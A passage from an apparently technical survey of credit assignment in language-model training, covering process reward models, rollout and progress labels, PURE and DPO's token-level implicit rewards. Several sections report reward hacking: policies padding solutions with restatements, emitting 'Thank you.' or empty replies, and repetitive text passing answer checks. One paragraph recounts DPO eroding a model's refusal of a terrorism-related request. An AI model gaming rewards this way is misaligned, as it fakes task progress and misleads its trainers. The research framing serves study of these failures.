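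### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, and Math-Shepherd replaced them with labels derived from rollouts. In the Alibaba Qwen team's paper *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) followed this approach, generating eight completions from the end of each step. A step's soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer, and its hard label is "correct" if at least one does.

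The soft label is a value estimate like those VinePPO computes, so a process reward model trained on it predicts how likely the model that wrote the completions is to succeed from a given step. Lightman and colleagues' labels are instead ratings of the step itself.

### Labels for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it changes the success rate. They measure the change under a separate model, the prover $\mu$, which continues the solution from before and after the step. During training, the step is then worth

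$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)+\alpha A^\mu(s_t,a_t),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the progress score.

The prover has to differ from the policy. Subtracting $V^\pi(s_t)$ from the first term leaves the average gradient unchanged, so with $\mu=\pi$ the expression becomes $(1+\alpha)A^\pi$, which is ordinary training on outcomes with larger updates. A very strong prover succeeds whatever the policy wrote, so every step scores about zero. A very weak prover fails whatever the policy wrote, with the same result. A useful prover, which can be weaker than the policy, succeeds after some of the policy's steps and fails after others, and the steps that improve its chance of success are broadly the ones that improve the policy's.

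Setlur and colleagues report that earlier automatic step labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%. With progress scores, reinforcement learning on Gemma 2 models needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with an outcome reward model, and accuracy rose by more than 6%.

### A repaired mistake

Suppose a model has to work out 15 × 12 + 20 and writes:

1. Split 15 × 12 into 15 × 10 and 15 × 2.
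2. These are 150 and 40, so the product is 190.
3. Check: 15 × 2 is 30, so the product is 180.
4. Adding 20 gives 200.

Before step 1, the policy succeeds 80% of the time and the prover 60%. With some plausible success rates after each step, the labels are:

| Step | Human label | Policy's success rate after it | Hard rollout label | Prover's success rate after it | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
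| 1 | Correct | 0.85 | Correct | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 2 | Incorrect | 0.40 | Correct | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| 3 | None | 0.95 | Correct | 0.90 | +0.70 |
| 4 | None | 1.00 | Correct | 1.00 | +0.10 |

Step 2 is false, but at a success rate of 0.40 there is a 98% chance that at least one of eight rollouts repairs it, which makes the hard label "correct". The progress label penalises step 2 but gives the highest score in the solution to the repair, which was needed only because of step 2. Rollout labels can also err in the other direction. If the policy can't finish a valid method, all eight rollouts fail and the hard label for a true step is "incorrect".

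Even labels meant to measure only correctness depend on a convention about what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates steps into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and labels a step correct if Lean accepts the translation. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first error in a solution, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its model's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference but doesn't test that explanation directly. Translation errors can also produce wrong labels. One step used the true fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but was labelled incorrect because the Lean version named the theorem in a form that the installed library didn't accept.

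Outside mathematics, agreement can be much worse. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents and answers questions, then compared the labels with those of a frontier model. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the labeller had to decide whether a passage added "new useful information". Intermediate reasoning is the hardest kind of text to judge without seeing what follows it. The 0.12 is imprecise, though, because reasoning made up only a tenth of the audit.

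### Rollout labels against human and model judgement

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained process reward models on four sets of labels and tested each model in two ways. In the first test, the model chose one of eight solutions to each problem. The second, ProcessBench, is scored by F1, the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones. GSM8K is the easiest part of ProcessBench and Omni-MATH is the hardest.

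| Source of labels | Samples | Best of eight, accuracy | ProcessBench, average F1 | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison, because rollouts and the judge (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) labelled the same solutions. Training on rollout labels gave better results on easy problems and much worse results on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on the Qwen team's rollouts wrongly marked errors in 46% of the flawless solutions. One would expect this if completions often fail on hard problems even after correct steps.

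ProcessBench tests correctness, so it favours labels that measure correctness. Human labels give much better results, with less than a third as many samples as the Qwen team's rollouts. The gap is largest for solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. In these, the model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error 3.8% of the time, and the model trained on human labels 38.2%.

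The four models scored about the same when choosing between finished solutions, and all of them did worse than majority voting, which scored 66.2%. This test gives a model credit for accepting a solution with a right answer even if the reasoning is bad. Several public process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had mostly learned to grade answers.

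To clean up the rollout labels, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge located the error at the same step. The filter kept about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well on ProcessBench as training on the judge's labels. Their released 7B model, built with this filter, scored 73.5, compared with 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini, which was prompted to check the steps without special training.

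Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team argue that a process reward should judge the current step, and that forecasting success only adds noise. Setlur and colleagues argue that it should measure progress, since a policy may need to write trivial or even wrong steps on its way to an answer. The results don't settle this, because the Qwen team measured error detection while Setlur and colleagues measured the accuracy of trained policies. Checking other people's proofs requires a score that judges the current step. For credit assignment, a score that measures progress is better suited in principle, if the developer wants only right answers.

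### How summing rewards extra steps

The right way to combine step scores also depends on what they mean. Multiplying makes sense for probabilities that individual steps are correct. Rollout scores are successive forecasts of the same event, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. In the arithmetic example, the solution ends in the right answer, but the product of the policy's success rates is 0.32. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that for models trained on rollouts, selecting solutions by the last step's score worked better than using the product or the minimum. For models trained on human or judge labels, the product and the minimum worked better than the last step's score.

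In reinforcement learning, the usual return for a step is the sum of its score and all later scores. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this sum is the main reason process reward models lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. Its alternative, PURE, sets the return to the worst step's score for every step up to and including that one, and to zero for later steps.

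Take a three-step solution that restates the problem, makes a wrong calculation and reports the result. The returns, before subtracting any baseline, are:

| Step | Score | Return by summing | Return by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | +0.8 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Calculates wrongly | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Reports the result | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |

If the policy restates the problem twice, the sum of the step scores rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If it restates the problem ten times and calculates nothing, the sum is 8. If the reward is the minimum step score instead, it stays at −0.4 however many restatements come first, so padding does not raise it.

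Summing is a problem for only some kinds of step score. Progress scores add up to the final success rate minus the initial one, and a restatement that doesn't change the success rate adds zero.

Cheng and colleagues implement the minimum by changing the rewards and leaving the rest of the training code alone:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i.$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its score and the other steps' scores go to zero, so the ordinary sum equals the minimum score. At $T=0.1$, the paper's setting, the score of the wrong calculation in the example changes from −0.4 to −0.397.

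### The collapse and its repair

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. In one solution from the run, summing raised the probability of the three opening "thinking" steps and lowered that of the incorrect steps that followed, so the policy learned to think aloud instead of solving the problem.

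With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and took about 30% as many steps as training on checked answers to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. But every run that relied on the process reward model alone eventually failed. In the main run this happened at step 270, when the policy began to write "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. The minimum also contributes to this failure, because adding a step can never raise it, which makes a short reply with no errors safer than an attempt at the problem.

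Their fix was to check the final answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems and add that reward to the process reward. This prevented the failure and gave the best average:

| Training signal (Qwen2.5-Math-7B) | Five-benchmark average | AMC23 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process rewards, minimum | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Checked answers only | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Both | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

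Cheng and colleagues report 49.3 for the first average, but the five scores it summarises average 48.3. Nearly all of the improvement comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The scores also come from the best checkpoint saved during each run. The evidence that a few checked answers stabilise training is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they raise accuracy by five points.

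Summing step scores seems to be dangerous when a learned score supplies most of the signal, but tolerable when the true outcome is there to correct it. In *Logs of PURE*, the published training records, a run that summed the scores also trained stably when all 8,000 problems had checked answers. It reached an average of 51.2, compared with 50.9 for the run that took the minimum with the same number of answers.

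Two further failures came from other parts of the set-up. Cheng and colleagues used a baseline computed per step, which penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy learned to write one very long step. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process rewards doubled, long repetitive replies began to pass the answer check at training step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365.

### Tying each step to the outcome by conditional probability

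Later designs try to build the link to the outcome into the step score itself. (One branch derives step rewards from ratios of model probabilities, in the manner of DPO.) Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a network to predict $h(t)$, the probability that the solution goes irrecoverably wrong at step $t$ if it has not done so before. The chance that it survives all $T$ steps is

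$$S(T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-h(t)\big),$$

and the reward for a step is $r_t=\log(1-h(t))$. The rewards therefore add up to $\log S(T)$, the log-probability of a correct answer.

With risks of 5%, 50% and 10% at three steps, the rewards are −0.05, −0.69 and −0.11. They sum to −0.85, and $S(T)$ is 0.43. No reward is above zero, so padding a response with extra steps can't raise the total. The formula alone doesn't stop the policy from ending early to avoid later risks. To prevent this, the network has to classify a premature ending as a wrong step.

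The method assumes that a solution can't recover once it has gone wrong. The arithmetic solution doesn't fit this assumption well, because step 2 is false but the final answer is right. Since the answer is right, the loss pushes $h$ towards zero at all four steps, including step 2. If the network does assign step 2 a high risk, no later repair can raise $S$ again.

Training requires labels for whether the answer was right and, if it was wrong, where the solution first went wrong. Zhang, Shan and colleagues took the error locations from Math-Shepherd's labels. When the model chose between 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, its accuracy was 56.6% after training with all the locations, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 38.2% with none. Majority voting got 44.8%, so outcome labels alone were not enough even for scoring finished solutions.

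They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without any checked answers. When the rewards came from an ordinary process reward model, or from one that ranks neighbouring steps, replies became long and repetitive, and accuracy fell while rewards rose. This did not happen with the conditional model. Training with it gave an average score of 48.5 over six benchmarks, compared with 42.2 for PURE and 43.7 for training on checked answers alone. Part of that lead is probably luck, since one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems. Training with the conditional model scored 43.3 there and PURE 26.6, a difference of five problems, and adding checked answers to the conditional model lowered its score to 33.3.

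Phrases such as "let's check" became more common during this training. The counts don't show whether the checks corrected any errors, and the reward has no term for correcting errors.

### Rewarding information about the answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, do without a separate reward model. After each step they compute $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the policy itself assigns to the known correct answer. A step earns a reward only if it lifts this figure above its previous maximum:

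$$g_k=\max\Big(0,\;\ell_k-\max_{j<k}\ell_j\Big),\qquad \sum_k g_k=\max_k \ell_k-\ell_0.$$

Suppose $\ell$ starts at −2.0 in the arithmetic solution and then goes to −1.5, −2.5, −0.4 and −0.1. The four steps earn 0.5, 0, 1.1 and 0.3. If every rise counted, the third step, which repairs the mistake in the second, would earn 2.1, and a policy could collect more reward by making mistakes and correcting them. Rewarding only new maxima removes that extra reward, but it doesn't penalise the mistake.

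The method needs a reference answer for every training problem. It also assumes that a step making the answer more predictable has helped to solve the problem, but a step can do one without the other. Zhang's survey classifies such scores as proxies for causal credit unless someone calibrates them against actual continuations or interventions.

The step scores also affect credit only through their total. Wang and colleagues add them up, normalise the total within a group of solutions, as in GRPO, and give all the reasoning tokens in a solution the same process advantage. This favours solutions that made the answer more predictable, but the repair and the mistake within a solution get equal credit.

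In tests with a 3B model, the full method beat a GRPO baseline that used outcome and format rewards on all eight datasets, by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 11.0 on a set of science questions. Each figure comes from a single run. The full method also trains the policy to imitate its own correct solutions, and it weights the process term at 0.01 against 1 for the outcome, so these comparisons don't show that the step rewards caused the gain.

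## How DPO assigns credit through its implicit reward

DPO trains no value network and needs no labels on steps, yet a DPO-trained policy gives every token a number. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The implicit reward of a whole text is therefore the sum of its tokens' implicit rewards:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

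This sum can be computed for any two language models, so its terms do not necessarily represent credit. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed the conditions under which they do.

### From whole replies to tokens

The original DPO derivation by Rafailov and colleagues treats the reply as a single action. The policy that maximises the reward minus the drift penalty is then

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

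where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives the implicit reward plus $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels between two replies to the same prompt. Nothing in this derivation refers to parts of a reply.

The 2024 derivation starts again with single tokens as actions. Let $r(s_t,a_t)$ be the reward for one token, which may be zero everywhere except at the end. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward that any policy can get from state $s$, after subtracting the drift penalties still to come. It satisfies the soft Bellman equation:

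$$Q^*(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)+V^*(s_{t+1}),\qquad V^*(s_t)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q^*(s_t,a)/\beta}.$$

$V^*$ is zero once the text has ended. The equation is called soft because the second formula is a smooth version of taking the maximum over next tokens. The best policy chooses each token with probability

$$\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)=e^{(Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t))/\beta}.$$

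Taking the logarithm gives $\beta\log\pi^*=Q^*-V^*$. Substituting the soft Bellman equation for $Q^*$ and moving the reference policy to the left gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t).$$

A token's implicit reward is therefore its own reward plus the change in value it causes. This has the same form as $\delta_t$, which PPO computes from its value network.

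Over a whole text, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last values remain, and the last is zero:

$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_0).$$

Two replies to the same prompt have the same starting value $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels when we subtract one sum from the other. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the ordinary DPO loss. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived for whole replies in 2023 therefore also applies to rewards and values defined token by token, with no change to the training code.

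### What the derivation assumes

Both texts must start from the same state, or their starting values won't cancel. Both must also run to the end, because if an annotator compares two plans that have no answers yet, each sum still contains the value at the point where the text stops. The chosen token must also determine the next state, which it doesn't if another model or a tool adds text in between.

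Even when all this holds, the log-ratio measures credit for the annotators' reward only if training has found the optimal policy for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any language model is optimal for some token-level reward. A half-trained model therefore has consistent implicit rewards, but they may have little to do with what annotators wanted.

The implicit reward measures how each token changes the total reward the finished text is likely to get. It can't show where in the text the annotators' reward arose. As with segment scores, moving 0.3 of reward from the answers after plan A to the plan itself leaves every complete text with the same total, so the preferences, the best policy and the implicit rewards all stay the same.

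### Plan A and plan B under DPO

Let the reference policy be the model from the plan example, which is right 80% of the time after plan A and 50% after plan B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators prefer a right answer to a wrong one 73% of the time, and split evenly between two right or two wrong answers. If the policy writes both the plan and the answer, the values at $\beta=1$ are

$$V^*(A)=\log(0.8e+0.2)=0.865,\qquad V^*(B)=\log(0.5e+0.5)=0.620,$$

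$$V^*(s_0)=\log\big(0.5e^{0.865}+0.5e^{0.620}\big)=0.750.$$

Each plan's credit is the value after the plan minus the starting value, and each answer's credit is its reward minus the value after the plan.

| Trajectory | Implicit credit of plan | Implicit credit of answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, right answer | +0.115 | +0.135 | +0.250 |
| Plan A, wrong answer | +0.115 | −0.865 | −0.750 |
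| Plan B, right answer | −0.130 | +0.380 | +0.250 |
| Plan B, wrong answer | −0.130 | −0.620 | −0.750 |

The credits in each successful trajectory sum to 0.250, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting value. The plans' credits are a little smaller than their ordinary advantages of $+0.15$ and $-0.15$.

At $\beta=0.1$ the credits shrink to about $+0.021$ and $-0.026$, although the plans, success rates and rewards haven't changed. They shrink because $V^*$ is the value under the optimised policy, whereas ordinary advantages use the value under the current one. At $\beta=1$, the optimised policy answers correctly 92% of the time after plan A and 73% after plan B. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy is so small that the optimised policy is right more than 99.9% of the time after either plan, so the choice of plan hardly affects success. The remaining difference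 comes from the drift penalty, because the policy has to change its answers more after plan B than after plan A. With a large $\beta$ the policy barely changes, and the credits approach the ordinary advantages. At $\beta=10$ they are $+0.147$ and $-0.149$.

The change in log-probability is the credit divided by $\beta$, so a smaller credit doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change in behaviour. The optimised policy writes plan A 56% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 62% at $\beta=0.1$.

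The calculation also assumes that the policy can correct its answers as freely as the formula allows. A real model that gets half its answers wrong after plan B may keep doing so however small $\beta$ is, because it can't do the mathematics. For that model, plan A is worth more than the ideal credit of 0.021.

### What the loss compares

For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,w\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)\Big],\qquad w=\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big),$$

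where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of a whole text. All the tokens in both texts have the one weight $w$, with a plus sign in the preferred text and a minus sign in the rejected one. The loss compares only the two totals, much as GRPO gives every token in a reply the same advantage.

DPO assigns different credit to different tokens by comparing many pairs. If both texts in a pair use plan A, the terms for the plan are identical and cancel, so the pair affects only the credit for the answers. If one text uses plan A and the other plan B, annotators with the preferences above choose the text with plan A 57% of the time. Over many such pairs, training raises the probability of plan A more often than it lowers it.

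The token rewards that DPO adds up can differ, as they do in the table above, so *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) overstates the problem when it objects that adding them uniformly assumes every token contributes equally. But the loss does nothing to direct credit to the words that decided a particular label.

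### When the pairs determine the split

Suppose the data contain enough comparisons to fix the difference in total implicit reward between any two possible replies. Because the probabilities of all replies sum to 1, this fixes the probability of each one. A plan's probability is the sum over the replies that contain it, so its credit is fixed too. In the plan example at $\beta=1$,

$$\pi^*(A)=\frac{0.4e+0.1}{0.65e+0.35}=0.561,\qquad \log\frac{0.561}{0.5}=0.115.$$

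DPO's policy can't shift credit from every possible answer to the plan before it, because lowering the probability of every answer would make the probabilities sum to less than 1. Labels on whole texts can therefore determine credit for the parts, which they could not do for the segment-level reward model of Yin and colleagues.

With few pairs, many splits fit equally well. Suppose many annotators judge just two comparisons. The first sets plan A with a right answer against plan B with a wrong one. The second sets plan B with a right answer against plan A with a wrong one. In each, 73% prefer the right answer, so the loss is lowest when the text with the right answer leads by 1 in total implicit reward. Here are two policies that achieve this at $\beta=1$:

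| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of plan A | 0.561 | 0.400 |
| Right answers after plan A | 0.916 | 0.807 |
| Right answers after plan B | 0.731 | 0.876 |
| Credit of plan A | +0.115 | −0.223 |
| Credit of plan B | −0.130 | +0.182 |
| Totals in the first comparison | +0.250 and −0.750 | −0.215 and −1.215 |
| Totals in the second comparison | +0.250 and −0.750 | +0.744 and −0.256 |

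The second policy gives the better plan negative credit, yet its loss is the same as the first policy's. A third comparison, between the two texts with right answers, would rule out the second policy. Annotators would split evenly between those texts, so their totals would have to be equal, but under the second policy they are $-0.215$ and $+0.744$.

Real datasets are much closer to the case with two comparisons. UltraFeedback, which several of the studies below use, has about 60,000 pairs, while even a short reply has more possible wordings than any dataset could cover. How DPO divides credit within a reply therefore depends largely on how the network generalises from the texts it has seen. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) proves that DPO gives an optimal estimate of token rewards if a reply's reward is the sum of its token rewards. This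 assumption is easy to meet, because the whole reward can be placed on the last token. The paper adds that, in practice, how well the estimate measures a token's contribution depends on the quality of the training data, which is harder to ensure.

### Does the credit fall on the right words?

To see how DPO's implicit reward assigns credit to individual tokens, Rafailov and colleagues inserted errors into summaries. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on comparisons of Reddit summaries. One test post came from someone who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. In a correct summary of the post, they changed the offer to "250k" and the job to a "management position", then coloured each token by its implicit reward. The false words stood out, while the rewards of the other tokens changed little, even those between the two errors. The method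 also picked out a made-up "busted knee" and "iPhone" in other summaries.

The result is encouraging because no one had labelled single words for this model. But it rests on a few hand-picked examples with no error rate, and Rafailov and colleagues call for a larger study. Spotting a false detail is also easier than crediting a plan, because a reader who knows the post can tell that "250k" is false as soon as it appears, while the worth of a plan depends on text that hasn't been written yet.

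Rafailov and colleagues also tested the implicit values less directly, using search. If the derivation holds, searching for the most probable continuation under the DPO policy is the same as searching for the one with the highest reward plus future value. Beam search keeps several candidate texts and extends the most probable ones. With five beams, it raised win rates by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test posts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rates fell. They interpreted this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

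Jiang and colleagues found less precise credit assignment in one pair from UltraFeedback. The task was to sort the numbers 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order and give the first number in the new order. DPO rewarded the tokens almost uniformly, although it gave lower rewards to some errors, such as a misplaced "13". This is again a single example, and it comes from a paper proposing a replacement for DPO. Together, the two demonstrations show that DPO's credit can be sharp or blurred, but not how often each occurs.

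Their alternative, DPO-BMC, changes both the pairs and the loss. GPT-4 first edits the rejected text into a better one, using the preferred text as a guide and changing only the undesirable parts. Training then compares the edited text with the original rejected text. In the loss, each token that differs between the two gets a weight of

$$\lambda_t=1+\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)},\,\delta\right),$$

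and all other tokens keep a weight of 1. With $\delta=3$, which worked best, the weight runs from 2 for tokens the policy is sure of to 4 for those it finds unlikely. On held-out pairs, DPO-BMC ranked the preferred text higher 73.6% of the time, against 72.2% for DPO, and the average lead in implicit reward rose from 0.54 to 0.74.

| Method | Question answering | Mathematics | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
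|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 |
| New weights, original pairs | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Edited pairs, ordinary DPO loss | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 |
| Both (DPO-BMC) | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |

The first two columns give the accuracy of a Llama 2 7B model, and the last gives win rates for Llama 3 8B. In every column, the edited pairs alone helped more than the new weights alone. This would be expected if the loss can find the important words when the pairs isolate them, but some of the gain may come from GPT-4 writing better text. Making the texts share an opening was not enough. When the model wrote the rejected text by continuing the start of the preferred one, question-answering accuracy was 60.9, slightly below ordinary DPO.

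### Preferred texts can become less likely

The DPO loss requires only that the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected texts widen, and often both probabilities fall. A fall in the preferred text's probability is called likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. *ACPO* (2026) found that in a vision-language model trained with standard DPO, the implicit reward of preferred texts rose briefly and then fell steadily, along with that of rejected texts.

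Rafailov and colleagues explain part of this with an identity. If we average the implicit reward over the reference policy's own outputs, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big].$$

The right-hand side is zero before training and negative once the two policies differ. In the plan example at $\beta=1$, the average is $0.65\times0.250-0.35\times0.750=-0.10$. Texts with right answers still become more likely in that example, so the identity alone doesn't make preferred texts less likely. It does when preferred texts are typical outputs of the reference policy, and developers often make them typical by first fine-tuning that policy on them. On the Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected texts fell when Rafailov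 and colleagues did this. Without the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of preferred texts stayed above zero.

The lost probability must go to other texts, which may be bad. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) recounts a case that Razin and colleagues reported. The model Gemma-2B-it at first refused to list steps for a terrorist organisation to infiltrate a government agency. DPO training moved probability away from its refusals, and the model could then comply.

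*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) summarises earlier findings that displacement seems to be worse when the two texts in a pair are alike. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested a possible cause by taking one training step on one pair. The step made the preferred text and texts similar in meaning to it more likely, made the rejected text less likely, and had almost no effect on unrelated texts. If similar texts move together, lowering the rejected text's probability in one pair could also lower the preferred text's probability in another. The experiment doesn't establish that this effect causes displacement in full training runs.

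This complicates the case for lightly edited pairs, which isolate the important words but are also more alike. Jiang and colleagues sorted the UltraFeedback pairs into six groups by how much editing it would take to turn one text into the other, and trained a model with DPO on each group. Win rates were 7.7% for the most similar pairs, 10.5% for the third group and 7.9% for the least similar. Their edits still improved results in every group. How similar the two texts are may matter less than whether the remaining differences determine quality.

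Because of displacement, the sign of an implicit reward does not establish whether the text is good. A sound step can have a negative implicit reward because the optimised policy would usually do better from that point, or because training lowered the probability of all similar text. Comparing two alternatives from the same point is safer, because both have the same starting value.

### The most important tokens change during training

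The token rewards also keep shifting during training. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, August 2026) tracked the absolute value of each token's implicit reward through a standard DPO run. When tokens were ranked by this value, the top 20% early in training overlapped by only 56% with the top 20% late in training. Chance would give about 20%, so the early ranking contains some information, but using it to find the important tokens would give a substantially different set from using the late ranking.

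Earlier work had found large implicit rewards on punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reflects the early state of training rather than a flaw in the implicit reward. Their evidence is that the ranking of tokens gradually settles, but the overlap figures don't show whether the final top tokens are the ones that decided the preference.

A token's implicit reward also varied more between checkpoints when the reference policy was less certain of the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86, though the relation was weaker for tokens with large implicit rewards. A policy is often uncertain where it chooses between plans or starts a new step, so the credit assigned to intermediate text may be least reliable at those points.

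Se-DPO therefore weights each token's implicit reward in the loss and recalculates the weights throughout training. A small network sets each weight from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference policy's uncertainty, and the weights in each reply average 1. In a separate run, the top 20% of tokens by learned weight overlapped by only 33.6% between the early and final checkpoints. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preference pairs chosen by the reward model ArmoRM, were:

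| Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 30.6 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| Weights set once, early in training | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Updating the weights clearly beat freezing them on the first two benchmarks. The frozen weights come from the end of a warm-up phase, by default the first 4% of training, when the policy still differs little from the reference policy. The comparison therefore shows that credit computed very early is a poor basis for weighting, but not that later credit is accurate. The MT-Bench score fell below that of the model before DPO, which suggests that the new weights improved some qualities at the expense of others. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this trade-off.

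### Credit gathers at the start of a reply

DPO tends to change the beginning of a reply the most. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a DPO-trained Llama 3 model diverged from its reference policy at each token of its replies. The divergence was high in the early tokens and fell sharply as the reply went on.

They then cut both texts in every training pair to their opening portion and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what was left. Its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

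| Part of each text kept | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 21.5 |
| 25% | 21.1 |
| 33% | 23.5 |
| 40% | 24.9 |
| 50% | 25.2 |
| 100% | 24.9 |

DPO worked as well when trained on half of each text as when trained on the whole. Reward models trained on one dataset gave a similar result. Their accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 75.9% after training on full texts, 76.4% after training on the first 40% of each text, and 69.9% after training on the first quarter.

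Truncating the texts breaks the condition that both are complete. Training probably still worked because a label on a whole text is also evidence, though noisier, of how promising its opening was.

Early concentration can be consistent with correct credit. A token's implicit reward includes the change in value, and if the opening largely determines how good a reply will be, later tokens can change that value little. The reference policy may also continue a good opening well without DPO training. But the same pattern would appear if the policy had learned only to open its replies in a style annotators liked. Qi and colleagues lean towards this less favourable explanation, and warn that such training may improve benchmark scores without bringing the full reply closer to what people value.

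The kind of text matters too. In their illustration, the prompt asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each reply gives its answer in the first sentence and explains it afterwards. The early tokens contain the answer, so a method is right to credit them. A long solution gives its answer at the end, and the decisive mistake may come halfway through. Keeping only the first half of such a solution could remove both the mistake and the answer, and results from general chat data don't show that DPO would still find the mistake.

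## DPO with preference pairs for single steps

Developers can spare DPO the search for a mistake in a long solution by giving it pairs that differ only at that point. They take one unfinished solution $s$, meaning the prompt and all the steps so far, and two alternative next steps: a preferred step $a^w$ and a rejected step $a^l$. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, apply the ordinary loss to the two steps alone:

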